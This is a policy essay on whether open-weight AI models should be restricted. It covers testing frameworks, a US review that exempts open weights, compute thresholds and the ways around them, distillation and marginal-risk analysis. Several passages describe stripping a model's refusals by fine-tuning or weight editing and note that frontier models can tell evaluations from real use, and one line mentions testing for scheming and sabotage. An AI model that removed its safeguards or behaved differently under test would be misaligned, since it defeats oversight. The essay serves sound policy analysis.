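A ban on publishing weights would let the companies that build powerful models decide who could use them and on what terms. Howard warned that restricting release would "concentrate all AI power in the hands of big tech". Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) argues that American rules that penalise open models would favour closed systems at home and give other countries the lead in open ones.

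Customers who depend on a closed provider can lose access to its models. In the summer of 2026, the White House and Anthropic disagreed about how serious a security vulnerability was. Export controls followed, and according to Axios they forced the company's Fable and Mythos models offline for nearly three weeks. A customer running downloaded weights could have carried on. Supporters of restriction can draw the opposite lesson, because they want someone to be able to shut down a flawed model. Which lesson one draws depends largely on whether one trusts the people who have that power.

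Closed developers can also act as a check on governments. In February the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic after a dispute over using Claude for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. A government can use an open-weight model for either purpose without the developer's cooperation. Publishing a model's weights takes power away from its developer, but some of that power may go to a government that is harder to resist.

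Open weights also spread only part of the power that AI confers. Running the largest models takes expensive hardware, training a successor costs far more, and companies can keep their strongest models for internal use. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* describes leading firms converging on publishing only models that lag behind their best. A threshold set at the frontier would therefore forbid releases that leading American companies seldom make. The worry about concentrated power would become much stronger if the threshold came to cover ordinary models, as the lowest thresholds proposed in 2023 now would.

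### Is open release the wrong target?

In *Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem*, danielms (2026), who discloses working for a company that serves open-weight models, argues that the debate is about the wrong danger. In this view, the biggest threat is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build ever more capable successors until nobody can contain them. Open models aren't capable enough to start this process, and laboratories behind the frontier lack the computing power to use them for it. The closed developers' internal models are far ahead, and danielms believes their lead is probably growing. danielms therefore proposes stopping frontier development, for example through the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act of Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. Stopping it wouldn't require a ban on open weights.

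Gold (2026), in *An open letter to Dario*, also wants to slow progress at the frontier, but by requiring more openness. He would make companies publish the weights of every model they offer to the public. Presumably, they would then earn less from each model and have less to spend on the next. Truth on the Market rejects a similar claim by Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, that open models will eliminate the investment needed to reach the frontier. It argues that free substitutes pose little threat if customers keep paying for the most advanced abilities. Gold's rule would also exempt the models that worry danielms most, those that companies use only internally.

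The case danielms makes is strong as an argument about priorities, because a rule on publishing weights does nothing about a dangerous model that its developer never publishes. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* adds that closed models have stayed about six months ahead of open ones for several years. If their developers had learned to make them safe, these models could give warning of a dangerous open model and help people prepare.

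But the argument concerns loss of control, and a terrorist who wants help with a virus doesn't need a model that can improve itself. The lead that danielms relies on would also shrink if closed developers stopped. Unless the halt also applied to open developers, including those in China, they could match today's best closed models within months and then publish stronger ones.

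## The case for testing and targeted safeguards instead of a ban

Some people would decide model by model rather than ban open weights or allow unrestricted release. Most of what a powerful model can do is harmless, so they want developers to look for the few abilities that could do great damage, remove or guard those, and publish everything else. They agree with supporters of restriction that nobody can recall published weights. But they don't think the size of a model's training run should decide whether its weights can be published before anyone has tested it.

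The best-known defence of this view is Anthropic's statement of July 27, 2026, in which Amodei describes two dangers. He worries most that an authoritarian government will build stronger models than the United States has and use them for military dominance or repression. Open weights have little to do with this danger, since the most dangerous model might be one that a government trains in secret for its own army. His second worry is that people will use powerful models for cyber or biological attacks, or that the models themselves will have serious alignment problems, pursuing aims their developers never intended. He thinks open-weight models may pose more of this second risk than closed ones. Even so, he sees no use in stopping American businesses from running Chinese models, because legitimate American businesses are unlikely to be the attackers.

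Amodei proposes chip controls, action against distillation and mandatory testing. The controls would also cover chipmaking equipment and include a crackdown on smuggling. He says industrial-scale distillation can bring Chinese developers to within a few months of the American frontier. The tests would check for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release. He welcomed industry proposals to exempt less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities.

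Only the testing requirement affects whether a developer may publish a particular model. The other two measures would make as much sense if every model were closed, and they would also hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors, so they need a separate defence. Amodei concedes that testing would have to be global to be effective, which means China's government would have to take part. He thinks limited cooperation against AI-assisted biological weapons may be possible because it is in China's interest too.

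### Testing a model as an attacker would find it

The most detailed account of how such testing could work is *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which came from China in November 2026. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) wrote it for Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, and Z.ai, which develops the GLM models. The framework is therefore partly a developer's own view of the rules it should follow, and it is not binding.

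The scheme would cover only models whose dangerous abilities approach or match the current frontier. The amount of testing would depend on how a model compares with the best closed models. A model ahead of them would get the most intensive evaluation, including an outside audit. A model level with them would go through standard tests, and one well below them would need only a simplified evaluation. Someone has to estimate where a model falls before testing it, so the scheme still needs an inexpensive first screen, which could be training compute.

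Tse and colleagues want a stricter standard for open-weight models than for closed ones. A level of hacking skill may be acceptable in a closed model, where monitoring catches some of the misuse, but unacceptable in a model that people can download. They would weigh the model's abilities against where people will run it, who might misuse it, and how well society could withstand the harm. A model could therefore fail one year and pass the next, after utilities and hospitals had improved their defences. However, the developer has to judge these factors as a whole, which leaves it plenty of room to reach the answer it wants.

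A model's refusals are easy to remove, so testers fine-tune a copy to comply with harmful requests, or edit its weights directly, and then measure the most dangerous performance they can get from it. Few users could remove the safeguards themselves, but one professional team can do it and post the resulting model for everyone else.

Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes how the American developer tested its models Inkling and Inkling-Small before publishing them. The company first ran its own tests of ordinary misuse, hacking, and knowledge of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It then gave four outside organisations early access to Inkling, including FAR.AI, which tested weapons and cyber abilities, and Apollo Research, which looked for scheming and sabotage. Finally, the company fine-tuned versions of both models to obey harmful requests and repeated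 the weapons and cyber tests. These versions remained comparable to existing open-weight models, so the company judged that publishing the weights was unlikely to add material risk.

Testing whether a model adds danger beyond that of models already released is sensible for a model behind the frontier. But once one careless company releases a dangerous model, every later model of equal ability passes. Small increases can also add up, as Tse and colleagues warn. If each release could be 5% more dangerous than the last, the danger would double after about 14 releases.

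If a model does badly in testing, the developer can add safeguards and test it again, but the best safeguards are hard to add after training. Tse and colleagues consider data filtering one of the most durable defences available, but it means leaving hazardous material out of the training data, so a developer has to do it before training starts. Safeguards added to a finished model cost less but are often easy to remove. A developer that discovers a dangerous ability after training may therefore have to choose between adding weak safeguards and training the model again.

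Thinking Machines is hopeful about filtering in biology, where much of the dangerous knowledge consists of specific protocols and results that a model learns from particular documents. But it calls the approach an open research question, because a capable model might infer what the developer had removed. Another idea is to train selected abilities into separate modules and withhold those modules at release. This would avoid retraining, but researchers have so far demonstrated it only at small scale.

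Tse and colleagues would also have developers retest the affected parts after any material change to a model's training data, training methods, architecture, tools or form of release. They acknowledge that the tests are becoming less reliable because frontier models can increasingly distinguish an evaluation from real use.

### Between closed and fully open

Tse and colleagues sort models into three zones after testing. A developer can publish a green model, must stage or restrict the release of a yellow one, and must suspend the release of a red one. A model counts as green only if the risk stays acceptable after someone removes its safeguards.

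*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), from the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, argues that developers should open a model only as far as they can demonstrate its safety. Under this approach, most models could remain open to everyone. If a frontier model exceeded a safety threshold but would be valuable to science, credentialed researchers could download the weights after checks like those that UK Biobank uses to protect medical data. Other people could experiment with the model in a sandbox, a controlled environment, without receiving the weights.

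With vetted downloads, one leaked copy would have the same effect as publication, and a leak becomes more likely with each researcher who gets the weights. A fine-tuning service avoids this risk because the weights stay with the provider. Thinking Machines runs one called Tinker, and says that customers can use their own data and training methods while the company can still monitor them and revoke access. Such a service would suit a firm that wants a specialised model, but would not help a hospital that wants to keep its records on its own machines.

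The clearest example of a staged release so far is Z.ai's GLM-5.3, from August 2026. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the model scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known vulnerabilities, ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It trailed both on ExploitBench, which tests turning vulnerabilities into working attacks. Z.ai at first let only selected security partners use the model. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that Z.ai also opened a public ledger of 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 open-source projects. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI said that, to his knowledge, no Chinese lab had previously cited safety in public as a reason for delaying a release of weights.

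*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts the two-week delay with the permanent restrictions at OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using the models most capable of such attacks. Two weeks may be enough for the maintainers of a few important projects to write fixes, but not for everyone who runs the software to install them.

The Manhattan Institute, a free-market think tank in New York, wants American labs to publish more open-weight models after independent testing. The leading labs don't release the weights of even their older models, partly because they fear distillation. They also want Congress to give them an antitrust safe harbour, which would legally protect them when they cooperate against security threats, including distillation. In October 2026 the institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* proposed that any lab claiming this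 protection should have to publish capable open-weight versions of its models on a predictable schedule, once they had passed independent risk evaluations. Programmers could then plan around American releases instead of starting with Qwen or DeepSeek.

This would give closed labs a reason to publish, which the other proposals don't. But a lab that would rather sell a model than give it away might welcome a failed test, since failure would excuse it from publishing. To prevent that, Congress could withdraw the protection from labs that made no serious effort to fix the problems the evaluators found.

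### What happens to a model that fails?

Mandatory testing only provides a warning unless developers are barred from publishing models that fail. If they are barred, testing is a release restriction that uses a capability threshold instead of a compute threshold. Some supporters of testing acknowledge this more clearly than others.

| Proposal | Who would judge the model | If the model fails |
|---|---|---|
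| Anthropic | Not stated | Not stated |
| Tse and colleagues | The developer, plus outside auditors for the strongest models | The developer suspends the release |
| Özcan and colleagues | Developers, using common standards | Vetted access, or no access to the weights |
| Thinking Machines | The company, with outside testers | Stop conditions still to come |
| Manhattan Institute | Independent evaluators | The weights stay private until it passes |
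| MacCarthy | A mandatory government review | A ban |

MacCarthy's answer is the most straightforward. Özcan and colleagues also face the problem, conceding that some future models may be too capable to release openly in any safe way, which would leave most of the world without access to them. Amodei can consistently oppose a ban on all open-weight models while supporting mandatory tests. But if failing those tests has consequences, his policy would ban some individual models, and open developers have good reason to ask which ones.

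A restriction based on ability still has advantages over one based on compute. It would let developers publish large, harmless models, and it would cover small, dangerous ones even if they took little compute to train. Developers could also become able to publish a model by improving its safeguards. Under a compute ban, no amount of work on safeguards makes a model publishable, so an open developer has little reason to do that work.

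Testing has two disadvantages. A developer might spend hundreds of millions of dollars on training before learning that it can't publish the model's weights, although it could still sell access. Testers might also wrongly pass a dangerous model, and its weights can't be recalled once they are published. If testers catch nine out of ten dangerous models and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one of seven dangerous models gets through is 1 − 0.9^7, or about 52%.

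Experts may also disagree about what result should count as a pass. Özcan and colleagues compare a National Academies report on AI and biology with one from RAND, a research organisation. Both groups concluded that AI could not yet create a biological threat without considerable human expertise. But they studied different kinds of AI and disagreed sharply about the urgency, so one supported continued monitoring and the other supported more active prevention.

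Without a common standard, each developer judges its own models. Before OpenAI published its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025, it fine-tuned them for malicious tasks and concluded that they were not substantially more dangerous than existing models. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel report in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that within weeks DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability without presenting comparable evaluations. Voluntary testing therefore burdens careful developers without protecting the public from models released by careless ones. In 2024, NTIA recommended that the federal government standardise testing and auditing methods where reasonable.

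### The American review and its exemption for open weights

President Trump started the federal review of frontier models on June 2, 2026 with an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). He told security agencies to develop classified tests of cyber ability, and told the director of the National Security Agency to decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers could voluntarily give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. One clause says the order does not authorise mandatory licensing.

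The threshold is thus based on capability, but only for cyberattack. It would miss a model that was dangerous because of its abilities in biology, where Amodei fears that attackers will have the greatest advantage. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) pointed out that gaps could also arise if major developers declined to take part or the government drew its criteria too narrowly.

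The review soon looked less voluntary. On June 12 the Commerce Department imposed the export controls that took Anthropic's Mythos and Fable offline. Two weeks later, at the government's request, OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that OpenAI said such a process should not "become the long-term default". On July 8 the administration cleared GPT-5.6 for a broad launch.

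The left-leaning Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that companies could hardly refuse after seeing what had happened to Anthropic. The right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) makes much the same charge. Just Security says a mandatory permit system would need a basis in statute, which the order doesn't invoke. Saif Khan, a former Biden adviser, complained of an "almost vibes-based system" for deciding which models to approve, according to PYMNTS. These are objections to secret and improvised rules, and a public test with a basis in law could meet them. The Center for American Progress accepts that a president may need power to restrict a model temporarily, but wants disclosure and judicial review, including for open-weight models.

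On August 4, officials presented the finished framework to leading AI companies at a closed meeting. *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) says that American open-weight models were reportedly exempt and that the White House had no plans to publish the text. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), citing American media, says that the review covers only closed American models with state-of-the-art cyber abilities, but that open models might be reviewed later if they made a breakthrough. Guancha's *硅谷被告知，中国开放权重模型将无需接受美方安全测试* (2026) relays a Bloomberg report that Chinese open-weight models were also exempt.

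MacCarthy attributes the exemption partly to a campaign by Nvidia and the new Little Tech Association against possible restrictions on Chinese models. He thinks they overshot by also winning an exemption from safety review. The administration had its own reasons. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross praised open models and warned that any regulatory regime would be out of date within 48 hours of completing the process.

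The exemption is backwards for safety, because review before release matters most for models that nobody can recall. It may have done little harm at first, because American open models such as Inkling were behind the frontier. It will matter more if an American company publishes a model that would have qualified for review if it were closed. GLM-5.3 came out ten days after the August meeting, and Z.ai delayed it voluntarily.

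The administration has since relied on companies to regulate themselves. Treasury Secretary Bessent had suggested an independent body modelled on FINRA, the American brokerage industry's self-regulator, that would give AI companies a large say in safety reviews. On September 29 Trump and AI executives signed an accord on voluntary standards and independent audits, and Trump planned a ten-person oversight board, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

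The August framework stayed secret. In September a coalition of left-wing and right-wing groups called for its publication, and Stan (2026) observed in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that open-source developers had largely been left out of the preview. By mid-October it was still unclear which models the framework covered, as Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions*. Open developers therefore had no public standard to test against and could not know what kind of breakthrough would end their exemption.

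## Does training compute identify the dangerous models?

Training compute is only loosely linked to how dangerous a model is, and the link is weakening. A compute threshold does give developers a public standard that they can check a planned training run against, but this is only useful if the models above the threshold are the dangerous ones.

### Why lawmakers count operations

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the fullest defence of training compute as a measure. A regulator can calculate it easily and use it to compare any two models. A company that rents out chips can check a developer's figure without seeing the model's design or data. And a developer can't simply cut compute to escape a rule, because the same methods would then produce a weaker model.

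Using more compute also costs more, so a high threshold exempts small companies and universities. An Nvidia A100, a common training chip of the early 2020s, can perform about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week. Reaching 10^26 would take about 10,000 of these chips running at full speed for a year. Heim and Koessler estimate that renting newer chips for such a run would cost $70 million, compared with $7 million for 10^25. They assumed an optimistic rental price and left out the cost of staff and any computing beyond the main run.

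Training compute is linked to danger in three steps. More compute lowers a model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text. Lower loss tends to bring more ability, and a more able model can do more harm. Heim and Koessler concede that each of these correlations is imperfect and call compute "a very crude proxy" for risk. If each correlation were 0.8 and compute were related to risk only through these steps, the correlation between compute and risk would be 0.8^3, or about 0.51.

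Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, written when GPT-4 was still a leading model, makes the narrower, more defensible claim that new dangerous abilities would probably appear first in the models trained with the most compute, because those had consistently been the most advanced language models.

### What the laws require

Three laws now use a compute threshold. A fourth rule lapsed and a fifth never took effect.

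| Rule | Threshold (FLOP) | Status | Main duties above the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | In force | Notify officials, test the model, reduce systemic risks, report incidents |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26, or 10^23 for mainly biological data | Revoked in January 2025 | Report training plans, security measures and test results |
| California SB 1047 | 10^26, at a cost above $100 million | Vetoed in September 2024 | Take precautions against mass harm, be able to shut the model down |
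| California SB 53 | 10^26 | In force since January 2026 | Publish safety information, report incidents |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 | Signed in December 2025, due to apply from January 2027 | Publish safety plans, report incidents |

EU law still presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high impact capabilities" and therefore poses systemic risk (European Commission, *Article 51*, text consolidated as of July 27, 2026). The developer can rebut this presumption with evidence about what the model can do (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, 2025). The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its abilities or impact are equivalent.

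The Act's open-source exemption doesn't cover models above the threshold. According to the European Commission's *Article 53*, developers who publish their weights under a free licence, along with information on the model's architecture and use, needn't prepare technical documentation for officials or for companies that build on the model. They still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. Once a model counts as a systemic risk, an open developer has the same duties as a closed one. It may still publish the weights, but it has to reduce the risks before release.

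Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to demand access to frontier models. The unit that evaluates them has 36 people, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). About 20 models appeared to exceed 10^25 FLOP at the end of 2024, and *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts 165 by the end of 2028, or more than four for each current member of the unit. Experts and EU governments have urged the Commission to update the threshold, but as of April it had not committed to doing so, according to *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026).

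Under President Biden's order of October 2023, developers had to report information but could still publish their models. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, knew of no model above the order's general compute threshold at the end of 2024. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

SB 1047 came closest to a release restriction. The bill required developers to be able to shut down a covered model completely, and open developers said they couldn't do that for downloaded copies. Legislators then limited the duty to copies under the developer's control. In his veto message, Governor Newsom asked whether a law should base its threshold on the cost and number of computations or "evaluate the system's actual risks regardless of these factors".

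SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, kept the 10^26 threshold but dropped the shutdown requirement. Developers must publish a report on each new frontier model, and those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and follow it. New York's legislature passed a stricter bill in June 2025, which would have barred developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill after legislators agreed to amendments that removed this ban and brought the law close to California's.

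### Getting more ability from less training

A developer can keep training a model that is just below a threshold. Ordinary fine-tuning adds little compute, typically less than 1% of the original run, and rarely gives a model new general abilities. Pistillo and Villalobos therefore want to distinguish it from retraining that is labelled fine-tuning. They use data from DeepMind's Chinchilla experiments, in which loss was roughly proportional to compute raised to the power −0.15. Loss also varied by about 1% by chance, so they look for a 2% fall, which is unlikely to be due to chance. That requires 0.98^(−1/0.15), or about 1.144, times the original compute, so they would count fine-tuning towards the threshold once it uses more than 15% of the original training compute.

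SB 1047 appears to have left a gap, because it counted fine-tuning only when the original model was already covered. A developer could have trained a model with 9 × 10^25 FLOP, fine-tuned it with another 2 × 10^25, and stayed outside the law with a total of 1.1 × 10^26. The EU AI Act and SB 53 also count later training. Heim and Koessler would count only the main training run, because so many people fine-tune the same model that nobody could measure every version. Their rule is easier to apply but will miss more compute as developers use more of it in later stages of training.

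Developers can also enlarge a trained model and continue training it. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that this technique, called model expansion, saves 20% to 76% of the compute. With a 76% saving, a model that would take 2 × 10^26 FLOP to train from scratch would need only 4.8 × 10^25.

Finally, users can apply more computation when they run a model, for example by letting it reason for longer or by generating many answers and keeping the best. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the usual run-time computation can compensate for training a model with about 100 times less compute. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warns that this could make training-compute thresholds ineffective, since a model trained below a threshold might match one trained above it. The gains flatten out, however, and a GPT-4-level model might gain little from most of a 100,000-fold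 increase. Lawmakers could count run-time computation too, but the total would then depend on how each person used the model.

The developer of a closed model can limit how much computation a customer uses on each request, but with open weights the limit is the user's budget. If an ordinary answer costs one cent, one that uses a thousand times as much computation costs $10. A company that answers millions of questions a day could not afford that, but an attacker may need only a few good answers.

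Heim and Koessler expected improvements made after the main training run to be worth at most 5 to 20 times more training compute, and suggested that regulators could leave a roughly tenfold safety margin. The estimate by Pistillo and Villalobos implies a margin of about 100. That would lower a threshold of 10^26 FLOP to 10^24, which is less than the compute used to train Qwen3-8B.

### Distillation and the accusation against Moonshot

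A developer can distill a stronger "teacher" model into a "student" to get some of the teacher's ability without repeating its training run. Pistillo and Villalobos cite one comparison in which the best distilled models matched ordinary ones with 60% less compute. Other cases suggest larger reductions, and Pistillo and Villalobos recommend that regulators allow for a factor of up to ten. A distilled model trained with 10^25 FLOP might then count as if it had used 10^26.

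In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot, of distilling its Claude models. It said they had used thousands of fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Says DeepSeek, MiniMax Distilled AI Models for Gains* (2026). Semafor's *US says China’s Moonshot stole from Anthropic* (2026) reports that the White House's July accusation over Kimi K3 was that Moonshot had improperly used Nvidia chips as well as Anthropic's Fable model.

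Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, accepted that developers can legitimately distil models to make smaller and more efficient ones. He objected to "large-scale, covert industrial distillation" of American technology, but CyberScoop noted that he gave no details of how the government knew Moonshot had done it. According to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*, China's Ministry of Commerce denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models and argued that distillation was widespread in both countries.

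Independent researchers were also doubtful. In *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, Shen (2026) reported that several pointed to the lack of evidence and some credited Moonshot's own technical innovations. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that many people doubted distillation could account for such a capable model. Moonshot may have copied from Fable and still have done most of the work itself. Without the government's evidence, outsiders can't tell how much copying from Fable contributed to K3.

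Whatever Moonshot did would have added little to the training compute that a threshold counts. If each of the 16 million exchanges in Anthropic's February complaint contained 2,000 tokens, they would total 32 billion tokens. By the usual rule of thumb, training a model with K3's 104 billion active parameters on all of them would take about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. That is 0.2% of the EU threshold and would cost about $14,000 at Heim and Koessler's prices. The student model would still need its own main training run, which would count toward the threshold, but that run might be much smaller than it would be without the exchanges.

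New York's legislature tried to deal with this in its June 2025 version of the RAISE Act, which also covered models distilled from a frontier model if the developer spent more than $5 million on computing for the distillation. The hypothetical run above would have cost far too little to be covered.

### How quickly a threshold goes out of date

Better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given ability even if nobody is trying to avoid a rule. Suppose that the requirement falls by a factor of g each year. A model with the ability that takes 10^26 FLOP today will then take this much after t years:

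compute needed = 10^26 / g^t

Estimates of g have risen. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses about 3, from a 2024 study, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of 2 to 6. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) scores many models on one scale of ability and compares the scores with the models' training compute and release dates. Its central estimate is that ability rises by 0.297 units a year at constant compute, and by 0.168 units when compute is multiplied by e (about 2.72). A year of better algorithms therefore raises ability as much as multiplying compute by e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6. For models with the best algorithms, the central estimate is 9.

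| Years from now | g = 3 | g = 6 | g = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 1.2 × 10^24 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^23 | 1.4 × 10^23 |

If g is 6, an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today would fall below the EU threshold in about 15 months. After three years, it would take roughly half the compute that Meta used for Llama 2 70B in 2023. A training run that costs $70 million today would then cost about $320,000, even if chips got no cheaper. If g is 3, the ability would take about 25 months to fall to the EU threshold.

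These values are uncertain, and the range around the central estimate of 6 runs from 1 (no progress) to 50. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) also finds that the gains depend heavily on scale. An earlier study had estimated a 22,000-fold improvement over ten years, but for very small models, trained with 10^16 FLOP, the improvement could be as little as 20-fold. Much of the progress came from the switch to the transformer, the design that current language models use. The same g may therefore not apply at lower compute, so the bottom row of the table is the least reliable. But AI companies increasingly use AI to do their research, which could raise g.

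The compute used in the largest training runs has been growing about fivefold a year. A fixed threshold therefore covers more models every year, while newer models below it can have the abilities that worried lawmakers when they set it.

As training becomes more efficient, regulators can lower the threshold, but it would then cover more and more small developers. Heim and Koessler also see reasons to raise it, which would exempt those developers but let more capable models through. An early draft of SB 1047 would have covered any model likely to perform as well as one trained with 10^26 FLOP in 2024. In principle, that rule accounts for more efficient training, but it requires someone to measure performance, which gives up the main advantage of counting operations.

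### Harmless models above, dangerous ones below

Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, argued that compute thresholds were "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". She pointed out that no government had justified choosing 10^25 or 10^26 over any other number, and that researchers had a poor record of predicting which abilities appear at which scale. Her employer, Cohere, turned her argument into a policy primer, *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024). Cohere develops language models, so it had an interest in how governments regulated them.

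Some of her best-known evidence concerns the number of parameters, not compute. The average score of models with up to 13 billion parameters on a public leaderboard rose from about 39% to 77% in two years, but partly because developers were training them on far more data, which takes more compute. Her comparison of Falcon 180B with Meta's Llama 3 8B is more convincing. The Llama model easily outperformed Falcon, although Meta trained it with less than a fifth of Falcon's compute (7.2 × 10^23 FLOP, on about 15 trillion tokens).

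A threshold can also catch models for harmless reasons. Hooker notes that a model needs more compute for each language it covers, so a rule based on compute burdens developers trying to serve many languages the most. She also objects that two models trained with the same compute count as equally risky, even if only one has learned to refuse dangerous requests. This objection is fair for closed models but matters less for open-weight ones, because users can remove the safety training.

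Compute thresholds also often miss dangerous models in specialised fields. Models for writing code generally need less compute than general ones, and Heim and Koessler say that specialised biological tools need about 100 times less. President Biden's order tried to allow for this by setting a lower threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences. The model xTrimoPGLM soon exceeded that threshold sixfold but did not appear to pose a markedly different risk. A developer could also have avoided the lower threshold by keeping biological sequences below half of the training data.

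Developers can also disagree about how to count training compute. Hooker complained that the rules didn't say how to treat mixture-of-experts models. For Kimi K3, counting every parameter gives a compute figure 27 times higher than counting only the active ones. Regulators can settle this by writing a better definition, but compute would still be only weakly linked to danger.

Hooker would replace fixed thresholds with one that adjusts automatically to cover the top percentile of each year's models, and would combine compute with several measures of performance. This would keep the number of regulated models manageable. But the threshold would track the frontier rather than a fixed level of danger, so a model could be restricted one year and exempt the next just because other developers had trained larger ones. Applied to open weights, the threshold would therefore work much like a mandatory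 delay on release.

### From a trigger for tests to a ban

Heim and Koessler agree with much of this criticism but think Hooker overlooked what compute thresholds are for. They would use compute only as a first filter to select models for closer examination. The safeguards required for each model would then depend on tests of its abilities. They think a cruder measure should have less burdensome and less final consequences.

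Suppose, for illustration, that 40 open-weight models exceed a threshold and thorough testing would find four of them dangerous. If the threshold triggers tests, the developers of the other 36 pay for evaluations that turn out to be unnecessary, whereas if it triggers a ban, the public loses those 36 harmless models. Neither rule catches dangerous models below the threshold, unless officials can also require tests of individual models, as the European Commission can.

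If new dangerous abilities do appear first in the largest models, a compute threshold can give officials an early warning, but it can't stop smaller models from acquiring the same abilities later. Suppose an ability first requires 10^27 FLOP and the ban covers publishing models above 10^26. With g at 6, better algorithms alone would let a developer legally publish a model with that ability after about 15 months, and distillation could shorten the wait. A permanent ban would therefore only delay the spread of the ability, while harmless models above the threshold would stay banned indefinitely.

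So a threshold good enough to trigger testing is not good enough to trigger a ban. It could justify a temporary hold, with the developer keeping the weights private until the tests are finished. Heim and Koessler allow for precautions based on compute as long as developers can drop them once they prove unnecessary, and a hold meets that condition because the developer can still publish later. The hold would need a deadline, because it would become a ban on every model above the threshold if officials could take as long as they liked over the tests or had too few staff to carry them out.

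## How much harm does an open release add?

Testing a model before publication, or holding it back for a time, is justified only if the published weights would let people do harm they couldn't do otherwise. This marginal risk can be small even when a model's capabilities are alarming. If a criminal could get the same help from a search engine, an older open model or a resold account with a closed provider, withholding the new weights would change little.

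### Estimating marginal risk in six steps

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, proposed a method that many later analyses use. They adapted it from threat modelling, in which computer-security specialists work out who might attack a system and how. One of their worked examples concerns people who use AI to find weaknesses in software automatically:

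1. **Name the threat.** The analyst specifies who would misuse the model, how, and with what resources. In the example, the attackers range from lone hackers to groups backed by a state.
2. **Describe the existing risk.** Attackers found weaknesses automatically long before language models existed. They used tools such as fuzzers, which feed a program odd inputs until one makes it fail.
3. **Describe the existing defences.** Defenders run the same tools on their own software, put several layers of protection around it, and pay outsiders who report flaws.
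4. **Estimate what open models add.** In early 2024 Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that criminals had succeeded in finding flaws automatically with open models.
5. **Ask how easily defenders could respond.** They can build language models into their own tools, and they have better access than attackers to the systems they protect.
6. **State the assumptions.** The estimate assumes that defenders will keep their advantage in tools and invest in using them, and that better models won't greatly change the balance between attack and defence.

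Kapoor and colleagues concluded that the marginal risk in this case was low, but reached the opposite conclusion about fake sexual images of real people. Photo-editing software had long made such images possible, but people can fine-tune an open image model to depict a particular victim, and someone with no skill can then use that model. By 2024 there had been several real cases, and good defences were hard to find. Many of these models run on a phone or a laptop, so a threshold aimed at the largest training runs wouldn't cover them.

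Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against their six steps and found that all but one of the studies were incomplete. The conclusions of those six studies could still be right, but none of the six showed on its own that open models had increased the risk. The gaps also help explain why experts disagreed. One researcher might show that a model gives accurate information about dangerous pathogens, while another might point out that the same information was already on the internet.

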